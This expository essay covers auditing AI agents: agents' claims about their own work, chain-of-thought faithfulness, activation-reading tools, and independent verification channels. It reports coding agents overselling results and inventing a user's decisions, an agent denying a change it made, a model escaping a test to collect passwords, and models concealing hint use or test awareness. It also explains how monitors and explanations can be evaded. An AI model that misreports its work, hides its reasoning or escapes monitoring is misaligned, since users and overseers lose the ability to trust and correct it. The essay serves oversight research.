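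These results show that a dishonest provider could overcharge without being caught, but they aren't evidence that any provider does. The audit is vulnerable because the provider supplies everything the auditor checks. A witness wouldn't fix this, just as one wouldn't have exposed the falsified tool calls at OpenAI.

### Agents' reports of their own work

When an agent finishes a task, the user usually reads its closing message rather than the full transcript. Some newer Claude models also write short progress notes for the user between actions, but Anthropic's API returns only a summary of each note. The user may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's account of its own work.

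*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, measured how often coding agents "oversell" their work. Transluce defines this as giving a reasonable user the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. The agent must have had the accurate information, but it need not have meant to deceive.

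The study used two collections of real sessions. One came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers working with coding agents. The other came from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge read each transcript in four steps:

1. It collected the agent's claims to the user about what it had done or checked, such as "All tests pass."
2. It looked for the evidence in the transcript, such as a test run and its result.
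3. It counted a claim as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have checked something that it never checked.
4. It excluded honest estimates, and any gap that the agent had specifically pointed out to the user.

The judge rated a case as severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but its question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

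| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 34.7% is the share of sessions with at least one misleading claim, including minor ones and ones that the agent later corrected, not the share of all claims that are false. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions came from a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The two collections differ in their users, and probably in their tasks, so the large gap between them is hard to interpret. Even at the lower rate, about one session in 18 has a misleading claim, which is often enough that a developer should check an agent's claim before relying on it.

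The reliability of these rates depends on the judge, Claude Opus 5. Transluce's staff edited its instructions by hand, tried them on 100 random sessions, and compared the results with a small human-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every case the judge rated severe, making the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong before deciding whether the rating should stand. Transluce does not report how often the judge agreed with people. The severe ratings were checked the most, so the 1.8% rate is probably more reliable than the 34.7% rate. The judge is also from the same family as the models used in most of the SWE-chat sessions, which may have made its ratings more lenient or harsher.

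Omissions were the hardest cases to catch. For example, an agent might call a change ready to merge without mentioning that it had skipped a required review. The judge can test a false statement against one or two transcript entries, but it has to check the whole transcript to notice that something is missing. The study may therefore have undercounted agents that misled users by leaving things out.

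Asking an agent directly doesn't always get an honest answer either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had made a change and denied it to its user.

### When an AI reviewer misses something

Companies have so many transcripts that they often ask AI agents to read them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used agents to search 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had escaped from a test and attacked outside computers. The search turned up three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed.

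ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a fourth incident, found in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The transcripts came from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. In the incident, which took place in January, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. It then left the test environment, found a password on another party's machine, gained administrator access and went on collecting passwords until it ran out of tokens.

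Anthropic explained that it had relied on agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Both are sensible reasons, and the company reported its own mistake. But its first account gave outsiders no way to notice that anything was missing.

METR's AI analysts had misjudged some of the transcripts they read, whereas Anthropic's search missed some transcripts altogether. Reading the others more carefully would not have fixed that. A better safeguard would have been a list of every test the company had run, compiled from its scheduling or billing records rather than by the agents doing the search. Staff could then have confirmed that the search had covered each test.

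### Links from claims to sources

One remedy is to attach each claim in a summary to the passage that supports it. Transluce, for example, required its judge to quote the agent's claim and the evidence word for word and give the location in the transcript. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears there. A person then has to read only a few lines to decide whether it supports the claim.

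Links work well against invented claims, because an agent that never ran the tests has no test result to link to. Links do much less to prevent omissions, since a summary can link every sentence to a genuine source and still leave out the most important fact. In the earlier example of five test runs with a single pass, the claim "All tests pass" can link to the run that passed without mentioning the other four.

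The harness can partly fill this gap by printing its own counts beside the agent's message, such as "Test runs: 5. Passed: 1. Test files deleted: 1." These numbers come from the record of actions rather than the agent's description of them, but they cover only what someone thought to include.

A link to hidden reasoning is of little use to the customer, who isn't allowed to read it.

### Reading a random sample

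A reviewer with access to the originals can compare some of them with their summaries. A person should choose that sample at random, rather than use the summaries to pick out interesting cases.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 summaries are misleading, and a reviewer reads the originals for 100 summaries chosen at random. The chance that a particular misleading summary is not in the sample is 900 in 1,000, or 90%. If it is not, the chance that the next one is also not in the sample is 899 in 999, and so on down to 891 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.35, so the reviewer has about a 65% chance of reading the original for at least one misleading summary.

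| Originals read, out of 1,000 | Chance of including at least one of 10 misleading cases |
|---|---|
| 100 | 65% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 300 | 97% |

To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 260 summaries. Even if none of the 100 sampled summaries is misleading, as many as about 28 of the 1,000 could be, at the usual 95% confidence level.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every misleading summary they read. People in the *ReTrace* study found raw reasoning long and repetitive, so a tired reviewer may overlook the sentence that matters. If reviewers notice only half of the misleading cases they read, the chance of finding at least one falls from 65% to about 40%. Planting errors would show how many of them reviewers catch, as it would with AI analysts.

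Like spot checks of a screen, reading transcripts at random usually misses a rare fault. If one of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts contained a break-in, a random sample of 100 would include it about 0.07% of the time. A reviewer could be more likely to notice a problem like Anthropic's by reading a few transcripts from every set. One transcript from the missed set might have shown that the test had internet access, which would have been a reason to read the rest.

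### Access for auditors

Providers could also keep raw reasoning from the public but show it to auditors who are contractually bound to keep it confidential. That would largely address worries about copying and misuse, since showing it to a few auditors is much less risky than showing it to every customer.

Auditors have good reason to want the raw reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that when models exploit a flaw in a test, manipulate data or follow instructions planted by an attacker, they often state this openly in their raw reasoning, though the final answer may give no sign of it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open models, gpt-oss-120b acknowledged in its reasoning that the question contained a hint about the answer, then replied with only the letter "B". Other answers gave technical justifications that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.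 A summary might have left out the admission, and a customer who saw only the summary couldn't tell.

OpenAI gave raw reasoning to the investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face, so such access is possible, but it came by invitation after a serious incident. A standing arrangement would be more useful because an auditor could compare summaries with the original reasoning before anything went wrong and publish how often the two differed.

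An auditor would also need some assurance that the provider hadn't rewritten the reasoning after the model produced it. The provider could hash the raw reasoning as soon as the model finished, sign the hash, and send it to the customer with the answer. In a later dispute, the auditor could check the provider's text against the customer's copy of the hash. As in AEX, the hash would need a nonce so that nobody could work out a short text by guessing.

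The customer still couldn't read the reasoning, and a provider determined to cheat could sign a false version at the start. But the provider would have to do so before it knew which answers anyone would question. In the login review, it would have to decide before any break-in whether to hide the sentence about the untested password.

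## Whether genuine reasoning text explains the answer

Suppose the provider lets an auditor read the raw reasoning behind the login review. The text is complete, its signature is valid, and a recomputation shows that the advertised model generated it. It ends with "I traced the password check line by line and found no way past it, so I approve the change." The auditor knows that the model generated this text and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the model approved the change because of the tracing.

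When a model picks the word "approve", its calculation draws on everything that came before: the code, the comment about the security team's approval, and the model's own reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning text. In the simplified example below, the model approves if the contributions add up to more than zero. (In a real model they don't separate this neatly.)

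| Part of the text | Contribution towards approving |
|---|---|
| The code | −1.0 |
| The comment | +1.5 |
| The reasoning | +0.3 |

The total is 0.8, so the model approves the change. It would still approve without the reasoning, with a total of 0.5, but without the comment the total would be −0.7 and the model would reject the change. The comment therefore decided the verdict, although it doesn't appear in the reasoning. Signatures, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the model carried out this calculation, but not which part decided the verdict.

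Researchers often overlook this gap. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Planting a hint

To find out what influenced an answer, researchers can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and repeats the test on other models. It has four steps:

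1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 5 of those 20, its rate is 25%, because the other 80 questions don't count. The actual rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

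Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewarded models for exploiting hints. The models came to rely on the hints more, but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

These results mean that the absence of a factor from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it had no effect. Suppose the comment decides 100 of a model's 1,000 approvals, and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those and no others. The comment then decided 75 of the 975 approvals whose reasoning doesn't mention it. An auditor reading one of these can lower the probability that the comment was decisive only from 10% to about 7.7%.

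The 75% rate covers only questions on which a planted hint changed Claude's answer, and the hints took almost no effort to follow, so the results do not show that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. A hint can also act through the reasoning instead of bypassing it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility of a subtle bias that builds up mostly without being mentioned. In the login review, the comment might make the model slightly more likely at each step to treat an odd line as harmless. The reasoning would then actually lead to the approval, but it would leave out the comment's influence.

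### Replications and criticisms

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open models with the same six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. Five of the types added text to the prompt, and the sixth only reordered the options. The five that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the table shows the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
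| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag in the prompt contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the new judge was more lenient. A rate from one such test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do with differently worded hints.

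The figures also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 produced those above by deciding whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a procedure that accepted certain key phrases at once and sent the remaining cases to three other models. For the same texts with the professor hint, this procedure gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. A model might write "the professor thinks it is C" and then argue for C on other grounds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is an admission.

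Young counts every switch to the hinted option as influenced by the hint. Some of these switches probably had nothing to do with it, because a nearly undecided model may change its answer after any change in wording. Counting them could make some honest reasoning look unfaithful.

Even so, the raw reasoning was far more informative than the final answer. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

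*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The researchers generated 128 reasoning texts per question and calculated how often a hint would appear at least once in a given number of attempts. With a professor hint and 16 attempts, the rate was close to 90% for the small model gemma-3-4b-it and below 50% for two other models. These figures don't help an auditor much, because the auditor has only the one text that came with the approval. A model that acknowledges a hint in only 10% of its attempts would still do so at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time.

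*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without planted hints, which addresses another objection, that such hints are artificial. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether login check A is safer than B and when asked whether B is safer than A, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length reasoned more faithfully, but not perfectly.

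The hint test is harder to run on newer models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 uses hints "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, which makes the test less informative. The post disputes that the test has stopped working, but if a model follows only 10 hints in 1,000, researchers have 10 cases to judge. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automatic measures of faithfulness fail on questions the model would have got wrong without the hint.

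### When the model needs its reasoning

METR, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that complete faithfulness is a higher standard than most safety work needs. It compares the reasoning to a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, a reader should be able to see the work there.

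METR tested this with questions that models could answer only by using a clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the reasoning almost always revealed enough for an automatic monitor to notice that the model had used it.

Emmons and colleagues found a similar effect in Google's Gemini models in 2025, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extended the test to eleven models. In the simple version, a data tag in the prompt contains the answer, while in the complex version the model has to calculate it from a hint. For example, the hint might state that the answer is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the answer is D. A judge model then checks whether the reasoning shows the intermediate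 steps or just names a letter. According to the study, the original finding holds robustly across models.

The two sets of experiments are consistent because Chen and colleagues used hints that a model could follow without any work. In the login review, tracing an empty password through several functions is hard to do without writing it down, but deferring to a comment is easy. A correct trace that leads to the verdict is therefore fairly good evidence that the model did the work, but much weaker evidence that no comment influenced it.

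Researchers use the term *monitorability* for how well a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning. Monitorability can be high even when the reasoning leaves out a lot. If the reasoning mentioned a decisive factor 95% of the time instead of 25%, finding no mention of it would reduce the probability in the earlier example from 10% to about 0.6%.

How long this will last is uncertain, because a more capable model can do more of a task without writing anything down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease" from the model's official documentation. OpenAI adds that its concerns rest largely on adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It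 concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

One such technique is to repeat the experiment on the case in question. An auditor who suspects the comment influenced the model can run the review 20 times with it and 20 times without. If the model approves 18 times with the comment and 6 times without, the comment affects the decision, regardless of what the reasoning contains. But the auditor has to suspect the comment first, and a long prompt contains thousands of other details that could have influenced the model.

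### Turning activations into words

Reviewers could use a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, to decide where to look. Activations are part of the calculation that produces the answer, so they may contain influences that the model never wrote down, but they are hard to read. Earlier tools broke them into entries from a learned dictionary, and people then had to label the entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary English.

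Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the version that Anthropic uses. It works as follows:

1. Software records the activations at one token and one layer of the model under study. (A layer is one stage of the model's calculation.)
2. It feeds these numbers into a second model, the *verbalizer*, at a point where the verbalizer would normally receive a word.
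3. The verbalizer writes a few short passages describing what the numbers represent.
4. A third model, the *reconstructor*, sees only this description and tries to recover the original numbers.
5. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor get close. It also trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer has never received activations in place of a word, and it writes nonsense when it first does, so the researchers first train it on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these examples by reading a passage and guessing what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of it.

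The score for a reconstruction compares its error with the error from always guessing the average. Suppose the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. If guessing the average gives a typical squared error of 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. Training on the initial examples brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

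In an experiment similar to a hint test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that set a reward for even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the readings. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a reading, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the reading had captured something that affected the answer, although the behaviour depended on small details of the setup and apparently did not appear through Anthropic's public API.

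In another case, a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The readings suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model gave the same result. A reviewer with only the text probably couldn't have told this from a lucky guess.

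### How researchers check the readings

Nobody can look up what a model's activations mean, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their readings indirectly. One check is to change something that should change the reading. They took readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript and looked for signs that Claude had recognised a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed such signs in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. In ordinary programming sessions, such signs appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing tests. Rewriting the test prompts to seem more realistic reduced the signs or left them unchanged.

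*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the verbalizer only paraphrases the prompt. The test used three modified copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The prompt was identical, but the verbalizer gave three different answers, so it must have used the activations.

The readings also contain many invented claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports on claims from the Opus 4.6 verbalizer that researchers could check against the text Claude was reading. The text supported 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims about a particular person or thing, and 24% of claims about finer details.

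Verbalizers for smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the verbalizers' claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one example from a verbalizer the researchers trained themselves, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the reading contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The readings were still informative enough that another model, given only a reading, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

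Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. For example, the name "Kristopher Ellis" may help because it indicates that a person's full name comes next. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. A different training method slowed the increase in Lek's experiments.

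Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes matching an account to the activations it describes from detecting a false claim in that account. When the reconstructor compared the verbalizer's account of some activations with accounts of activations from other conversations, it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same account with one claim falsified, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The reconstructor could also compare the accounts with the original activations, which a human reader wouldn't have.

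This draft covers only one verbalizer and treats the verbalizer's own account as the true one. Lek's results suggest that many of those accounts were already partly false, which may have pushed the figure towards 50%. The draft still suggests that an auditor should be wary of relying on any single claim in a reading.

In the login review, an auditor could treat "an earlier approval makes this look safe" as a lead, especially if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims were more likely to be true. A claim that "Maria approved it on 3 May" would deserve little trust. The error rates above cover only claims about the source text. A claim that the text doesn't support might still describe something the model inferred, and nobody knows how often claims about the model's own reasoning are right.

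### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe another method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the score of every word the model could output then or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They can apply those averages to any activations to rank the words the model is inclined to use. The method doesn't use a second model to write sentences, so its output can't be an invented story.

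Suppose the activations at one token are just two numbers, 3 and 1. On average, raising the first number by 1 adds 0.8 to the score for "bug" and 0.1 to the score for "safe". Raising the second by 1 adds 0.2 to "bug" and 0.9 to "safe". The score for "bug" is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6, and the score for "safe" is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2, so "bug" ranks first.

The lens often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it found "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding activations could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had not shown.

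Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, alongside a much larger amount of processing that it can't. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

This supports METR's side of the dispute about reasoning text, because the hard steps seem to depend on content the model can express. But the model may not have written that content down. And if most of the processing never takes a form the model can put into words, even the most candid reasoning would leave out some influences.

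The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its results for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise, and the researchers consider it approximate and incomplete. Its output is also a list of words, which is harder to interpret than a sentence. If the lens showed "approved" and "trust" during the login review, the auditor would have to guess whether the model was relying on the comment or had noticed that the comment was suspicious.

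### A reading is another output

The auditor receives an activation reading as text that a tool produced, so they have to ask the same five questions about it. Suppose the provider supplies a reading with no sign of the comment.

| Question | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Origin | The provider took the reading from another model, or used a verbalizer made for an earlier version |
| Integrity | An employee removed the sentence about the comment |
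| Completeness | The provider read 50 tokens out of thousands and missed the important one |
| Correct display | The auditor's program collapsed the end of a long reading |
| Faithfulness | The verbalizer described something that was not in the activations, or left out something that was |

Even an honest provider may give reviewers incomplete readings. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to examine every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one test scenario, Claude's written reasoning revealed awareness of being tested more often than the verbalizer's readings did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

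The origin of a reading is also uncertain, because a verbalizer is trained on one model and an auditor often has to examine a later, modified copy. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a verbalizer still works on lightly modified copies, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried.

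An auditor can take the readings from an open model independently, using one of Anthropic's released verbalizers. With a closed model, the provider extracts the activations and runs the verbalizer, and the auditor can't check an activation fingerprint without the weights. The auditor would therefore be checking the provider's evidence against more evidence from the same provider.

### Explanations that an owner can manipulate

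Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that the owner of a model can make its explanations misleading. They studied tools such as LIME, which explains a single decision by running the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple formula to the results. If changing an applicant's income often changes the decision, the formula gives income a large weight.

LIME's altered copies tend to be unrealistic; one might describe an applicant with 1.37 children. Slack and colleagues built models that detected such copies. The models decided real cases by a sensitive trait, such as race, but decided the copies by a harmless feature, so LIME reported the harmless feature as the reason.

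Anders and colleagues found something similar for explanations based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They showed that an owner can alter a model to give almost any explanation the owner chooses while its answers to realistic inputs stay the same, so testing those answers would not reveal the manipulation.

*ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to prevent some kinds of cheating. The owner first publishes commitments to the model's weights and to the random numbers that will determine the altered copies. For each decision, the owner then proves that the committed weights produced it and that the explanation is a valid result of running LIME on the same model. The owner therefore can't invent an explanation, compute it from a model that looks better, or try many sets of altered copies and keep the most flattering result.

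The proof doesn't stop the trick that Slack and colleagues described. If the committed model already detects altered copies, the owner can run LIME exactly as required and prove that they did, and the explanation will still name the harmless feature.

A provider that trains its own verbalizer might be able to mislead auditors in a similar way, because a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. The researchers behind *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started one verbalizer on deliberately false descriptions of text. After training, it scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were false or implausible. (The normal verbalizer was hardly reliable either, since only 7.6% of its claims held up.)

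Planting a particular message seems to be harder. The same researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description. Training removed it within 100 rounds, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A provider could add the message after training ended, but an auditor with the weights and the verbalizer might then notice that it doesn't help reconstruction.

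A proof like ExpProof's could, in principle, show that a committed verbalizer had produced a reading from genuine activations. This would establish the reading's origin and integrity without revealing the provider's weights. It would not establish that the reading is accurate, so a reading that named the singer as Kristopher Ellis would also pass.

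## What makes a second channel independent

A second channel is another route by which evidence about the same output reaches the reviewer. Two channels are independent to the extent that no single fault or person can make both of them wrong. An auditor who compares a provider's transcript with an activation reading from the same provider has two pieces of evidence, but one dishonest employee might be able to change both. A reviewer can judge independence by listing what the channels share.

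| What the channels share | How one problem can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Operator | A company that edits its transcripts also edits the billing records that would contradict them |
| Keys | A thief uses one stolen key to sign a false answer and a false log entry |
| Code | Two log viewers use the same library, which drops the same characters |
| Data source | Two auditors read the same harness log, which was false from the start |
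| Model | One model wrote both checking programs and misread the instructions both times |

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of falsified transcripts. If the checks are independent, both miss the same falsified transcript 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose both checks use the same program to load the transcripts, and in 2% of cases that program fails in a way that defeats them both. They miss all of those cases, plus 0.25% of the other 98%. That is about 225 cases out of 10,000, roughly nine times as many as they would miss without the shared failure.

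A third check that used the same program would hardly help, because the shared fault keeps the joint miss rate from falling below 2%. A cruder check that doesn't use the program would help more. Each original check misses 6.9% of falsifications by itself, including those missed because of the shared fault. Pairing one of them with a separate check that misses 20% lowers the joint miss rate to about 1.4%.

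### Separate authors make similar mistakes

Two checks may be independent if different people write them. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

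In a million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs tended to fail on the same tests, with as many as eight failing at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. One likely reason is that some parts of the problem were harder than others, since the students gave similar answers when asked what had caused them the most trouble.

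The Shape of Code also describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages.

| Language | Shared failures expected if independent | Actual shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

Shared failures were still rare, at about 4 in every 10,000 tests. They were accidental errors on a single problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often two tools would both miss a deliberate falsification. But it suggests that using models from different vendors is not enough to make two checks independent.

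### A tool that hides its own compromise

A shared tool is more dangerous if someone has tampered with it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic example, which involves a login program and a tampered compiler. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the executable code that a computer runs.

1. Thompson changed the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that he knew.
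2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. He therefore added another trick, which inserted both tricks whenever the compiler translated its own source code.
3. He compiled this version, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both tricks from the source code.

From then on, clean source code produced a rigged compiler, which produced a rigged login program. A reviewer could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* adds that the compiler also rigged the disassembler, the tool people use to inspect executable code, and that the victim never noticed.

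That last claim needs qualifying. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug in Thompson's trick made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, though Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to build apps with a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

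### Checking one compiler with another

Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion would rule out nearly all software. Wheeler replies that people have to trust others, but that they also need a practical way to check what they trust. His method, *diverse double-compiling*, developed an idea from Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler, A, is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code:

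1. A different compiler, T, translates A's source code. The result is a new compiler, B.
2. B translates the same source code again. The result is C.
3. The tester compares C with A, bit by bit.

B's executable code will differ from A's because T translates source code differently. But B should behave as an untampered A would, so C should be identical to an untampered A. If A contains Thompson's tricks, C will differ from A, unless T contains a trick aimed at the same source code.

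The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. T can be slow, or even malicious in unrelated ways. The tester can choose T after the attack, so an attacker would have to guess which compilers to rig. Separately written compilers may share ordinary bugs, like the students' programs, but they are very unlikely to share an elaborate self-copying trick by accident. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

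Passing the test shows only that the executable matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. The test also depends on how different the second compiler is. Developers applied the method to a compiler called GNU Mes on three operating systems and got identical results. Wheeler considers this only a limited increase in confidence, because all three systems used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

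### When a model writes the inspection tools

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That code may include software for inspecting Claude, such as programs that record, search or display transcripts. The figure doesn't show how much of that software Claude wrote, and it is not evidence that Claude has hidden anything in it.

An ordinary shared mistake is probably a more immediate danger than a deliberate trick like Thompson's. Suppose Claude writes both the program that records an agent's actions and the program that checks the records. If Claude wrongly assumes that a restarted session has no earlier entries, the recorder may drop those entries and the checker may not look for them. A deliberate trick would be harder to find, because the tools staff used to look for it might contain it too.

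A laboratory could borrow Wheeler's approach for tools that have a single correct output. For example, staff could write a small program to count the test runs in a transcript and compare its totals with those from Claude's program. The approach works less well for an AI reviewer's judgement, since two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an agent misled its user. Their disagreement would be a reason to read the transcript, but not proof that either was faulty.

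### Recording an agent from outside

An agent's harness usually keeps its own log, so a fault in the harness can affect both the action and the record. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) compared the log of Anthropic's Claude Code tool with two other records of the same commands: the network traffic between the tool and the model, and the operating system's list of programs that started.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
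|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The model's request for an action and the result sent back | What the computer did in between |
| Harness log | The request, whether it apparently succeeded, and how long it took | The final form of the command, and the harness's own housekeeping |
| Operating-system events | The programs that started and their final commands | The user's request and the reason for the action |

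In an ordinary run, the three records agreed. Holmwood then set up cases where they differed. In one, the model's command contained a placeholder for the computer's name. The network record and the harness log kept the placeholder, while the operating system recorded the name that replaced it. A placeholder for a file or folder could hide more important information.

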